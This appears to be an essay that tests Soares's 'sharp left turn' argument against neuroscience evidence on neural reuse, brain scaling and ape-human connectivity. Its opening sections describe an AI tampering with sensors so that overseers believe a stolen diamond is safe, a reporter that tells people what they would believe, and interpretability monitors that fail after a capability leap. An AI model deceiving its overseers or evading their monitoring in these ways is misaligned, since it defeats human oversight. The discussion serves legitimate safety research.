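# Neural reuse in human brain evolution, and what it says about AI systems that suddenly become more capable

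## Why does it matter for AI whether the human brain reused old circuits?

People speak, prove theorems and build rockets with a brain inherited from apes that did none of these things. Neuroscientists have long asked how much of that older brain humans kept, and whether the new abilities depend on new circuits or on old ones that gained additional functions, which they call neural reuse. Since 2022 the question has also mattered in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as the only known example of a mind suddenly becoming far more capable, and they use it to predict how AI systems will behave.

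One of these lessons is that tools for reading a mind's internal workings may fail when the mind gains new abilities. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), he imagined an observer who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The animals have hunger instincts but cannot yet grasp why evolution gave them any, and the observer plans to deal with that once they are clever enough. By the time primates appear, the observer has more or less decoded the visual cortex, the brain region that processes sight, and has a decent idea of what an animal is picturing. Then one lineage invents an internal language and a stock of abstract concepts, and the observer's tools are "quite lacking" for following its thoughts about topology,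 the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending.

Soares offers this as an illustration, in a few sentences, and cites no neuroscience for it. But it includes a claim about real brains, and a good deal of evidence bears on that claim.

### The "head" that reports what an AI knows

Soares was arguing against a plan to train one AI system to report what another one knows. The plan comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so that the diamond appears safe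 after a thief has taken it. To predict the doctored footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain information about the tampering, but the people watching the screen cannot see that information.

Christiano and colleagues considered adding a second "head", or reporter, to the predictor. This extra output would use the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. This could fail because two different reporters would get every easy question right: one that translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, and one that works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The second would answer that a stolen diamond is still there if the footage would fool a person. Christiano and colleagues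 also anticipated that the predictor's concepts might not match a person's. A predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

Soares added a claim about timing to what others had already said about the gap between machine concepts and human ones. In his dialogue, an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes to train the head alongside the AI as it grows more capable, so that the head can raise the alarm as soon as the AI starts to contemplate deception. (Soares warns that he may be misrepresenting the people in these dialogues.) Soares replies that the AI's concepts may change so fast that the head's abilities "fall off a cliff" just when they matter most. If the head does keep up, it is capable enough to decode an alien mind, so it has probably been through the same leap itself, and someone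 has to explain why it still reports honestly.

Soares calls this leap the sharp left turn. In a companion post of the same year, *A central AI alignment problem*, he describes an AI that begins to perform well so far outside its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its makers intended, does not carry over to the new situations and fails. Soares says the AI need not rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans outstrip the other animals without ever having been able to redesign their own brains.

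His central comparison uses inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism gets copies of its genes into later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favoured apes that scored well on this measure, and did so by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. Humans eventually became able to understand the measure, but they also invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving. The imaging story is about whether the observer could still read the brain, which is a separate question from whether the circuits behind human drives really stayed the same.

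Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute. Researchers can look up every number in such a network, but they have trouble knowing what the numbers mean. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give a good example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In late 2024, a small language model kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarize the results in English. When the model reached the word "bigger", some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model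 got the comparison right.

Something close to the head now exists. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes language models, called oracles, that were trained to take in another model's activations (the numbers it produces as it runs) and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In one test, the inspected model had learned to steer a player towards the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the secret word and the aim of the game.

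How researchers build these oracles bears on Soares's dilemma. In the setup that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, the oracle and its target are the same chat model, each with its own small set of added weights. An oracle made from the target's own base model should keep pace more easily, at least if someone trains a new one for each new model. The worry about faithful reporting remains, and the early evidence is mixed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the activations of a secret-keeping model can give an oracle a blind spot for particular concepts, rather than making it a better specialist as one might expect. That experiment used a word game, which is far from the kind of leap Soares has in mind. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes it as unsettled whether trained readers of this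 general type explain what a network represents or exploit shortcuts.

Soares supports interpretability research and wants more of it. But he thinks it solves the hard part of the problem only if, among other things, the tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the leap, and he doubts they will. He uses the story of the mammal brains to illustrate that doubt.

### The argument in four premises

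Soares tells a story and does not set out a proof. For the story to be a reason to expect trouble from AI, though, four things have to be true:

1. The human lineage made a leap in capability.
2. The leap reorganized cognition in the brain.
3. Someone who could read the earlier brain could not have read the later one.
4. AI training is similar enough to brain evolution that we should expect the same there.

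Hardly anyone disputes that human abilities leapt past those of other animals. As evidence, Soares notes that humans with machines can fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal, and that they reached the moon without first being bred over generations for rocket engineering.

The claim that the brain reorganized is much less secure. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) accepts the leap but attributes it to culture, which let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. Soares also says that technological knowledge accumulated in culture, not in the genes, so he and Pope agree more here than their conclusions suggest. Even on Pope's account, something in the brain is different, since a person who has learned topology has thoughts that no ape had, but this is a weaker kind of reorganization than new wiring.

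Nobody has tested whether the observer would fail. The nearest real case is neuroscience. A reader commenting on Soares's post pointed out that scientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time studying the brains of other animals. A reply attributed this mostly to ethics. The same commenter, sketching what Soares would probably say, thought it "too strong" to call a perfect understanding of a chimpanzee brain useless for understanding a human one. On this reading, understanding the human brain means solving a new problem in addition to the chimpanzee one, and in the AI case there will be very little time to solve it. This claim is more modest than the story first suggests, and more plausible.

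The comparison between evolution and AI training has drawn the most criticism. Pope thinks the two processes differ so much that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution in either direction. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, takes the danger more seriously than Pope does but also calls evolution "not a great analogy". Yudkowsky and Soares still base much of their book's argument on the comparison, according to *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post that suggests animal breeding as a closer match.

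The argument from human evolution fails if any of its four premises is false. Even then, future AI systems could become illegible for reasons unrelated to human evolution.

### Parts, connections, contents

"Reading" a brain can mean several things, and the premise about the observer is hard to judge until we separate them. Knowledge of an earlier brain or network can still apply to a later one, or fail to apply, at three levels.

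**Parts** are the components and the operation each one performs. A plumber who has worked only in old houses still knows what a valve does in a new one, but that knowledge won't help with a device the plumber has never seen.

**Connections** are the wiring between the parts. A metro map made before a new line opened still shows the stations in the right places, and most of the old routes still work, but a traveller who relies on it will miss the quickest way across town.

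**Contents** are what the system represents and what it does with its parts and wiring. Suppose an engineer listening in on an office telephone exchange can trace every call and follow every word. If the callers switch to Hungarian one morning, the engineer can no longer understand them, even though the wiring is unchanged.

In Soares's story, the observer cannot read the brain because its thoughts come to involve an internal language and abstract concepts. The story doesn't require any change to the visual cortex. A brain could keep every old circuit, put each to new use, and still become unreadable in the way he describes, so evidence of reuse alone cannot refute him.

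Whether the human brain reused old circuits affects how much understanding the observer has lost, which matters when time is short. If the circuits that handle topology perform the same basic operations they performed in an ape, the observer knows where to look and roughly what kind of computation happens there, and only has to learn the new subject matter. If evolution instead built new circuits and let the old ones fall idle, the observer has to start from nothing.

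It also matters which of the AI's concepts researchers need to detect. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far* explains a simple tool called a linear probe. Researchers find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as cats, and then check how close the network's current state is to that direction. A probe can't detect a concept for which nobody has found a direction. But a probe for cats should keep working as long as the network represents cats in the same way, even if the rest of the network has changed a lot. A safety team that wanted to catch deception might therefore not need to understand the AI's topology, provided that the leap in capability left the representation of deception unchanged. Soares's story does not address this case.

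### Some brain terms

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse when the input is strong enough. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which is a few millimetres thick. Anatomists divide the cortex into cortical areas, patches that differ in their layers of cells, their connections and what they respond to. Fibre tracts are bundles of the long extensions that connect neurons in distant areas. Roughly, neurons and areas belong to the level of parts, tracts to the level of connections, and what the firing represents to the level of contents.

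Homologues are structures in different species that descend from the same ancestral structure. They can have different functions, as a bat's wing and a human hand do, so researchers try to match brain areas across species by position, cell layers and connections. If they matched areas by function alone, they could never discover that a function had changed.

Most of what is known about which human brain areas take part in which tasks comes from functional MRI. It measures neural firing indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen as active neurons draw in a fresh supply. These changes peak about five seconds after the activity. The scanner records the brain as small cubes, typically two or three millimetres on a side, and a single cube of cortex holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. So when two tasks activate the same spot, they may be using the same neurons or different ones packed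 closely together. Much of the evidence on neural reuse has this weakness. Electrodes can record single neurons, but surgeons place them in human brains only for medical reasons, and most such recordings come from animals.

Interpretability researchers can read every activation in a network, which gives them much better access to their subject than neuroscientists have. Yudkowsky and Soares still think neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs.

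The "earlier brain" of the thought experiment no longer exists, and brains leave little behind except impressions on the inside of skulls, so researchers reconstruct it from living relatives. The human line split from the macaque line about 25 to 30 million years ago; macaques are the monkeys most common in brain research. It split from the chimpanzee line probably 6 to 8 million years ago, though estimates range more widely. A feature that all three species share was most likely present in their common ancestor. But neither animal is that ancestor, and chimpanzee brains have been evolving since the split for as long as human ones. When a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's, researchers need a third species, often the macaque, to tell which of the two changed.

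## What is neural reuse, and what else could have happened?

Neural reuse happens when a brain circuit that already does one job takes on another, often while keeping the first. A species can also gain an ability when evolution copies an old circuit and changes the copy, enlarges an existing circuit, or builds something new. An observer with a map of the old brain would make a different mistake in each case, so we need to tell the cases apart before asking which one happened in humans.

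### Workings and uses

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson states the idea most fully in *Neural reuse* (2010). He proposed a version of it in 2007 and developed it further in a 2014 book, *After Phrenology*. On his account, a circuit can keep acquiring uses long after its original function is in place, without first being injured or losing that function. The circuit may hardly change, because a new use may require only new links to other circuits.

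Anderson borrows the terms "working" and "use" from the philosopher Vincent Bergeron. A circuit's working is the single, fairly simple operation it performs for every larger system it belongs to. Its uses are the tasks those systems carry out. One of Anderson's examples, which he calls speculative, is about how we move our eyes to point the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest, at something. Part of that job might be re-centring a grid on any chosen square, which would be the circuit's working. Its uses would include reading, following a moving object, and perhaps reading Braille with a fingertip, which doesn't involve vision.

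This also gives Anderson a way to separate reuse from plasticity, the brain's general ability to change with experience. In plasticity, a circuit gets a new use because its working has changed, whereas in reuse the working stays the same. But *Précis of After Phrenology* (Anderson, 2015) calls reuse a form of plasticity. The narrower sense of reuse is the one that matters for the observer, because a map of workings stays correct only if the workings stay the same.

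A diagram in the 2010 article shows what reuse would mean for a whole brain. It has six regions and two mental functions, with lines joining the regions that are active together. In the reuse picture, both functions use many of the same regions but combine them differently, whereas in the picture Anderson rejects, each function has its own set of regions, with little overlap. Under reuse, if we letter the regions A to F, the first function might pair A with B, C with D, and E with F, while the second pairs A with D, C with F, and E with B. A scan that showed only which regions were active would look the same for both. An observer with an old map would recognize all six regions, but would be wrong about which ones were working together and so about what they were doing.

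In some animals, researchers can observe neural reuse in individual cells, which is clearer evidence than anyone has for human thought. In a commentary on Anderson's article, Niven and Chittka describe a cluster of about 30 neurons in a crab that drives two rhythms, one for chewing and one for a later stage of digestion. At least one identified neuron takes part in both.

### Three predictions and how they fared

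Anderson's own theory is the massive redeployment hypothesis. It starts from the thought that evolution will often do better to use existing parts for a new task than to develop new circuits. He derives three predictions:

1. A typical brain region should serve many different kinds of task.
2. Older regions should serve more kinds than newer ones, because they have been available for longer.
3. Newer mental functions should use more regions, spread more widely. By the time such a function appears there are more useful parts to draw on, and no reason for those parts to be neighbours.

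If evolution had instead built a dedicated circuit for each function, we would expect specialized regions and compact circuits, which save on wiring.

To test the first prediction, Anderson pooled 1,469 functional MRI experiments in eleven domains: carrying out actions, inhibiting them, watching them, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. All the experiments used subtraction, in which researchers scan people during the task of interest and during a control task that is as similar as possible, then subtract the control activity from the task activity. In a language task, the activity caused by seeing the words should therefore mostly cancel out. With the cortex divided into 66 regions, the average region was active in about nine of the eleven domains.

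That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a single experiment was enough for a region to count as active in a domain. The experiments reported 10,701 activations, or about 160 for each of the 66 regions, so a few stray activations could make a region count as active in several domains. Anderson also divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 patches of about 1.5 square centimetres. The average active patch served 4.3 domains, and 92% of active patches served at least two. This is better evidence, though each patch would still hold about 16 million neurons, and pooling results across people can exaggerate overlap.

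The philosopher Colin Klein pointed out that functional MRI seems to track the signals arriving in a region more closely than the signals it sends out. A region might therefore appear active because it is receiving signals, without contributing anything to the task. Anderson accepted this and answered that scans need support from experiments that interfere with the brain directly. In one experiment he cites, magnetic pulses over a region near the back of the left hemisphere disrupted both people's awareness of their own fingers and their ability to compare numbers, so the region probably contributes to both.

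The second prediction was hard to test because scientists don't agree on which parts of the cortex are older. Anderson used position as a stand-in for age, assuming that areas at the back are older than areas at the front, though he called this an oversimplification. His 2007 analysis found a correlation of -0.412 between how far forward a region lies and how many tasks it serves. The larger set of experiments gave a correlation of -0.312 between position and the number of domains. Both correlations are negative, so regions further forward tended to have fewer uses, as predicted.

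Squaring the correlations shows that position accounts for about 17% and just under 10% of the variation between regions, so most of the variation is unexplained. Neither correlation looks like a fluke (p = 0.003 and p = 0.011). Anderson concedes that the effect is modest but argues that its direction is still striking, because under the traditional view the visual areas at the back should be the most specialized. That is a fair point against the traditional view, but it doesn't show that age is the cause.

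The assumption about age is weak. The neuroscientist Oscar Vilarroya called it "highly contentious", and Petrov, Jilk and O'Reilly objected that position correlates with many things besides age. Exceptions are also easy to find. The motor cortex is old, since rats have one too, but in humans it lies in front of large parts of the parietal and temporal lobes that expanded greatly in the primate line.

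Even a brain region's age is hard to define, because old regions keep evolving. The biologist Paul Katz gives the example of two closely related voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles don't. In males, much of this difference comes from the number of receptors for one hormone in a part of the forebrain that is older than mammals. When researchers used a virus to add the receptor to meadow voles, the animals preferred their partners more strongly.

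To test the third prediction, Anderson compared how widely the activations for eight domains were scattered across the brain. Language was the most scattered, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. The high rank of language and the low ranks of perception and action fit the theory. But only seven of the 28 pairs differed significantly, and language was not significantly more scattered than reasoning, memory, emotion or imagery. Emotion and memory also rank above visual perception, though neither evolved recently. And "language" covers varied tasks, such as reading, listening and speaking, which could scatter the activations regardless of when language evolved.

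Anderson also used the scatter to argue that each region's workings are fixed, and this argument is a large part of his case. Long connections use more energy than short ones, so if any small region could learn to do anything, new functions would form among neighbouring regions. They apparently draw on distant regions instead, which suggests that each region can do only certain things. The reasoning is sound, but it is only as strong as the data on scatter.

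### Reuse or just several uses?

All of this evidence comes from living people, so it shows that many tasks now share regions but not which use came first. Justin Jungé and Daniel Dennett made this objection in their commentary. They argued that Anderson had a strong case for what they called multi-use, but that reuse also requires an original function that the circuit has kept, which he had not identified. Petrov and colleagues added that a child acquires many abilities at the same time, so a circuit that serves several of them may never have had a single original function. The philosopher Maria Brincker suggested that the same could be true over evolutionary time, since a primitive circuit might have served perception, attention and emotion all along.

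Researchers therefore need to compare species to show reuse in evolution. Anderson largely agreed. In his reply, he described the evolutionary story behind his hypothesis as an oversimplified armchair account, and he welcomed the suggestion to look in other animals for circuits that work the same way but have different uses.

### The other possible histories

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word exaptation in 1982 for a feature that is now useful for something natural selection did not originally shape it to do. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Exaptation is broader than neural reuse because it covers every part of the body and does not require the old function to survive.

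Sometimes the old function does disappear. In the desert locust, some of the neurons that help control flight have counterparts in wingless segments of the abdomen, and these counterparts can also reset the rhythm of the wingbeat. Niven and Chittka report a suggestion that the counterparts are left over from circuits that once moved appendages the locust's ancestors lost. If so, an observer who had mapped these neurons in the ancestor would recognize them in the locust but mislabel their function.

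The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain how people learn skills too recent for evolution to have built circuits for them. Writing is only about 6,000 years old, yet people who can read have a patch of cortex on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place whatever script they use. Dehaene and Cohen argue that a new skill has to use a "neuronal niche", meaning circuits that already do something similar and are flexible enough to redirect. The redirection happens within one lifetime, so every generation has to repeat it. The further the skill is from what the circuits did before, the harder it should be to learn and the more it should disturb their old function. Experiments are needed to measure how large that disturbance is.

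Mukta Chakraborty and Erich Jarvis proposed in 2015 that evolution can copy a whole neural pathway, much as it copies genes. The original pathway keeps its function, so the copy can change. Their main example is vocal learning. In songbirds, the circuits for learned song lie next to circuits that control other movements and have a similar layout, as one would expect if the song circuits began as a copy of the movement circuits.

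Pathway duplication is closer to what programmers mean by reuse than neural reuse is. As Anderson notes, a program can copy a component whenever it needs one, but when a brain reuses a circuit, two tasks share the same tissue. The tasks can then interfere with each other, which separate copies would avoid.

A copy that lies right beside the original can fall inside the same cube of a brain scan and look like reuse. Jungé and Dennett described a related possibility, in which one area contains many groups of neurons with similar abilities and the brain assigns each group to a single task.

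Klein suggested a test for such cases. Neurons respond less when they have just been active, so researchers could have people repeat one task until a region responds less, then switch to another. If the response stayed low, the two tasks would probably be using the same neurons. Anderson doubted the result would be easy to interpret. The effect is well established when people see the same thing repeatedly, but less so when they repeat the same kind of task, and practice on the first task might make the second easier. He preferred to look for interference between tasks.

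Three simpler histories are also possible. In plain enlargement, a circuit gains neurons and keeps doing the same job, perhaps in finer detail or over longer periods. In replacement, a new circuit takes over the work and the old one falls out of use. This would be the worst case for someone relying on the old map, particularly if the old circuit stayed active but no longer affected behaviour, because they would still get readings from it and might trust them. Finally, a new circuit could evolve from scratch for a new function. Everything on the old map would still be right, but the new ability would be missing from it.

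| What happened | The old function | What an observer with the old map gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neural reuse | Usually continues, with possible interference | Which circuits work together, and for what |
| Exaptation in general | May continue or disappear | The purpose of a familiar structure |
| Neuronal recycling | Continues, weakens or shifts within one life | What a patch of cortex responds to after training |
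| Pathway duplication | Continues in the original | Misses the copy, or mistakes it for the original |
| Plain enlargement | Continues, often with more capacity | How much the circuit can handle |
| Replacement | Passes to a new circuit | Watches a circuit that no longer does the work |
| New circuit from nothing | Continues unchanged | Has no entry for the new function |

A real brain could combine several of these. Evolution might enlarge a region, copy one of its pathways, and then put the copy to three uses.

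### Can anyone test it?

Suppose scans show the same region active when people parse sentences and when they plan hand movements. A defender of reuse can say that the region's working is to handle sequences. If the region later turns up in studies of face recognition, the defender can switch to something vaguer, such as combining parts into wholes. Some description will always cover every use on the list, so unless researchers can identify a working without looking at the list first, no evidence could refute the claim that the working stayed the same. The idea of reuse also risks becoming trivial, because any two tasks differ in some way, and describing tasks finely enough would make every region in the brain an example of reuse.

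In *Neural Reuse and the Nature of Evolutionary Constraints*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf deals with the triviality by requiring that the uses be conceptually distinct. If he carries coffee in his travel mug on Monday and hot coffee on Tuesday, he hasn't reused the mug in any interesting sense, but he has if he carries soup on Tuesday instead. Similarly, a brain area that prepares movements in general and reaching movements in particular has one function, but it arguably has two if it also helps people switch between tasks.

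Rathkopf then raises a harder problem. Brain regions change which other regions they work with within minutes as people move from one task to another, so each region contributes to many tasks. Macaque brains appear to do this too, which suggests that the trait dates back at least to our common ancestor. But if regions have been switching between tasks since then, natural selection has had little chance to specialize any of them for one kind of content, such as faces. We would have to describe a region's ancient function in very abstract terms, for example as turning the strength of incoming signals up or down. A supposedly new function would then look like the old one in a new setting, and it would no longer be clear that anything had been reused.

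The obvious counterexample is a patch of human cortex that responds strongly to faces, which surely mattered to our ancestors. Rathkopf answers with a 2017 experiment in which Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised three monkeys without letting them see faces. After 200 days, the monkeys' corresponding patch showed no preference for faces. The experiment was small, but it suggests that monkeys inherit something less specific there than a face detector.

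Rathkopf still accepts the idea of evolutionary reuse. Darwin observed that almost every part of a living thing has probably served other purposes, and Rathkopf sees no reason to exempt the brain. His argument does little to weaken Anderson's version, which already says that a circuit's operation stays the same and only its task is new. But it does mean that we can't infer a circuit's ancient role from the familiar task it seems to perform today.

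*Network Modularity as a Foundation for Neural Reuse* (2022) argues that the findings Anderson and others cite don't adequately support the theory's basic principles, and looks for that support in newer methods of studying brain networks. Another difficulty is that brain injuries sometimes take away one ability and leave a related one intact, which is hard to explain if the two share circuits. In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli's explanation is that the brain has spare circuits that can do the same work. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Overlap between two abilities would count as evidence of reuse, while any separation could be attributed to redundancy unless someone could say beforehand where the spare circuits are.

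A well-known experiment on ferrets challenges the idea that workings are fixed. Researchers rerouted signals from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That area developed some of the organization of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Several commentators took this as evidence that a circuit's input determines what it does. Anderson replied that the ferrets saw less sharply on the rerouted side, which suggests that the tissue had predispositions that the new input only partly overcame. He now described workings as emerging with experience and becoming stable in the mature brain. This is more plausible than strictly fixed workings, but it means that a map of a circuit stays accurate only as long as the circuit keeps receiving the kind of input it developed with.

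Anderson admitted that his scans fit several rival accounts. A region might perform more than one basic operation, contain several circuits too close together to tell apart, or have no operation of its own and get its function entirely from the regions it works with. He thought other evidence counted against these accounts, especially cases in which two tasks interfere with each other or one seems to inherit features from another. This evidence can also be ambiguous. Training children to tell their fingers apart improves their number skills, which Anderson attributes to a shared circuit that stores items in order. Michaux and colleagues attribute it to children's experience of counting on their fingers. Anderson called his view an "empirical bet" that researchers will find basic operations that account for each circuit's many uses.

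Bergeron's commentary suggests a way to identify a brain area's working, meaning the operation it performs across its different uses. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is heavily involved in language, and macaques have a homologue of it but no language. One proposal is that the human area picks out rule-based patterns in things that unfold over time. Researchers could look for the same operation in the macaque area while the animal handles objects in sequence. If they found it, they would have identified the working without relying on language. If they found something quite different, that would cast doubt on the claim that the two areas share a working.

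The observer in Soares's story would be in a better position than any neuroscientist to run such tests, because the observer would have recorded the old circuits before the new uses appeared. But the notes would have to describe the operations those circuits performed. A note saying only that a circuit was active when the animal looked for fruit would be little help once the animal's descendants were using the same circuit to read.

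## What physically changed between the ape brain and the human brain?

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's, but most of its areas have counterparts in apes and monkeys. The best-documented differences are in the amount of cortex, where some important long fibre tracts between areas end, and how strong those tracts are. There are also smaller differences, including in some cells of the reward system.

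### More neurons, in roughly primate proportions

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four counts, which range from about 79 to 95 billion. He calculated that the average for men could plausibly be between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. Still, the lowest of these nine counts, about 62 billion, is nearly twice the 33 billion that *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives for gorillas. The same review gives 28 billion for chimpanzees, and *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives 6.4 billion for macaques.

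The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group produced the 86 billion figure, has argued that this is the number to expect in a primate with a brain our size. Across primates, brain mass and the volumes of grey matter (mostly cell bodies) and white matter (mostly fibres) rise predictably with the number of neurons. Her group's *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain fits these rules. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain fits too, and it isn't the highest among primates. The paper concludes that our brain is "not extraordinary within primates", apart from its number of neurons.

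As cortex size increases across species, neuron density falls faster in other mammals than in primates, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. This is why, although whales and elephants have larger brains than humans, they have only 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12 to 16 billion in humans.

Goriely objects that researchers have built such scaling rules on very small samples. The human brain is roughly what the primate rules predict, but the data are too limited to support a claim of an exact fit.

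A brain can have the expected total and still have grown unevenly. Association cortex, the part that is neither primarily sensory nor motor, seems to have grown most. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's century-old figures, in which prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. But if this share rises with brain size across primates, some of the unevenness may be normal for a larger primate brain. Barton and Venditti argued in 2013 that human frontal lobes are not relatively large, whereas Donahue and colleagues reported in 2018 that humans have a larger share of prefrontal cortex than chimpanzees or macaques. Such findings depend partly on where researchers draw the border of prefrontal cortex.

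Among living species, only humans have working versions of two genes that probably contributed to the growth, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL. Both began as partial copies of older genes, and both make the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply more. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues added ARHGAP11B to marmosets, small South American monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The experiment doesn't show how much of the human enlargement the gene caused.

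### Does every human area have a counterpart?

More cortex could mean more areas or just larger ones. In *Comparison of human ventral frontal cortex areas for cognitive control and language* (2014), Neubert and colleagues looked at the lower side of the frontal lobe, which includes Broca's area. They scanned 25 people and 25 macaques and measured functional coupling, meaning which other parts of the brain become more and less active in step with a given area. Eleven human areas had coupling patterns similar to those in macaques. A twelfth, in the outer part of the frontal pole at the very front of the brain, was distinctively human.

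Even the matching areas differed between humans and macaques in some of their interactions with other areas. In humans, areas throughout the back of this region interacted with association areas for hearing, whereas in macaques different frontal areas did.

A human brain area with no match in the macaque might still have developed from older areas. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, one of the human frontal regions least like anything in a macaque. It is active when people judge in advance how well they will do at a task. The researchers trained four macaques to choose between two puzzles about moving dots. One could be hard but always brought a reward if the monkey solved it, while the other was easy but brought a reward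 only some of the time.

In the macaques, activity in one area (45a) tracked the chance of solving the hard puzzle, and activity in another (47/12o) tracked the odds of a payout on the easy one. Disrupting either area with ultrasound made the monkeys worse at weighing the corresponding odds. Neither area's coupling alone closely resembled the human region's, but their combined coupling did. A search of the whole human brain found that this same region was the best match to the combination.

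Miyamoto and colleagues propose that an ancestral area expanded and that connections from its neighbour spread into part of it. If so, the "new" human area is a mixture of two old ones. But the match depends on which connections one compares. It held for eight regions involved in the task, while 22 unrelated regions showed clear differences.

Another candidate for a new area lies in a fold beside Broca's area. Verstraete, Lazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal operculum, a human-specific hub for the cognitive control of speech*, divided the fold into three parts based on their coupling in 31 people, then looked for each part in 18 anaesthetized macaques. They found no match for the front part, which in humans is active in step with the language areas. Anaesthesia alters brain activity, so failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one would be. The comparison also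 leaves out apes, so it can't show whether the area appeared before or after our line split from the chimpanzees', although chimpanzees lack the complete fold.

### How to measure a difference in wiring

Functional coupling is only an indirect guide to the fibres that connect brain areas, and diffusion MRI is a more direct one. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a scanner can estimate which way the fibres run in each small cube of brain, and software can join those directions into paths.

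Mars, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Whole brain comparative anatomy using connectivity blueprints*, used this technique to compare the whole human cortex with the macaque's. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, added chimpanzees, with scans of 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. Their method has four steps:

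1. The researchers choose 18 fibre tracts that all three species have. They define the middle of each tract by anatomical landmarks and let the software find the ends, because the ends are what may have changed.
2. For every point on the cortex, the software estimates how strongly each tract reaches it. Scaled to add up to 1, these 18 numbers are the point's connectivity profile.
3. The software compares the profile of each human point with that of every point in the other species. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ.
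4. The smallest value becomes the human point's score. A high score means that no point anywhere in the other brain has similar connections.

Mars and colleagues give the formula for a macaque point *i* and a human point *j*:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢₖ log₂(Mᵢₖ / Hⱼₖ) + Σₖ Hⱼₖ log₂(Hⱼₖ / Mᵢₖ)

Mᵢₖ is tract *k*'s share of the macaque point's profile, and Hⱼₖ is its share of the human point's. The ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which profile comes first, so the formula adds the divergences in both directions to give the same result in either order.

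Suppose there were only three tracts, and a human point had the profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) while a macaque point had (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The divergence from the human profile to the macaque one is about 1.08 (or 0.75 with natural logarithms), and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.80, for a total of 1.88. The first tract contributes 1.29 of this, since it makes up 60% of the human profile and only 10% of the macaque one. If another macaque point had the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the total would be just 0.13, and that would be the human point's score. *Cross-species standardised cortico-subcortical tractography* explains that current software adds a millionth to every value to avoid dividing by zero when a tract misses a point.

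Because all three species have all 18 tracts, this method can't reveal a new one. It can only show that a tract ends somewhere different or makes up a different share of an area's connections.

Bryant and colleagues found the greatest difference in the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the temporal lobe. The arcuate fascicle, a curved bundle that joins the frontal and temporal lobes, reaches this ridge much more strongly in humans than in either of the other species. The temporoparietal junction also stood out, especially on the right. In humans it receives a tract from the visual system, and it is active when people think about what others believe. In the upper frontal cortex, the main difference was a much stronger link with the parietal lobe. Slight changes in several tracts produced a smaller area of difference on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

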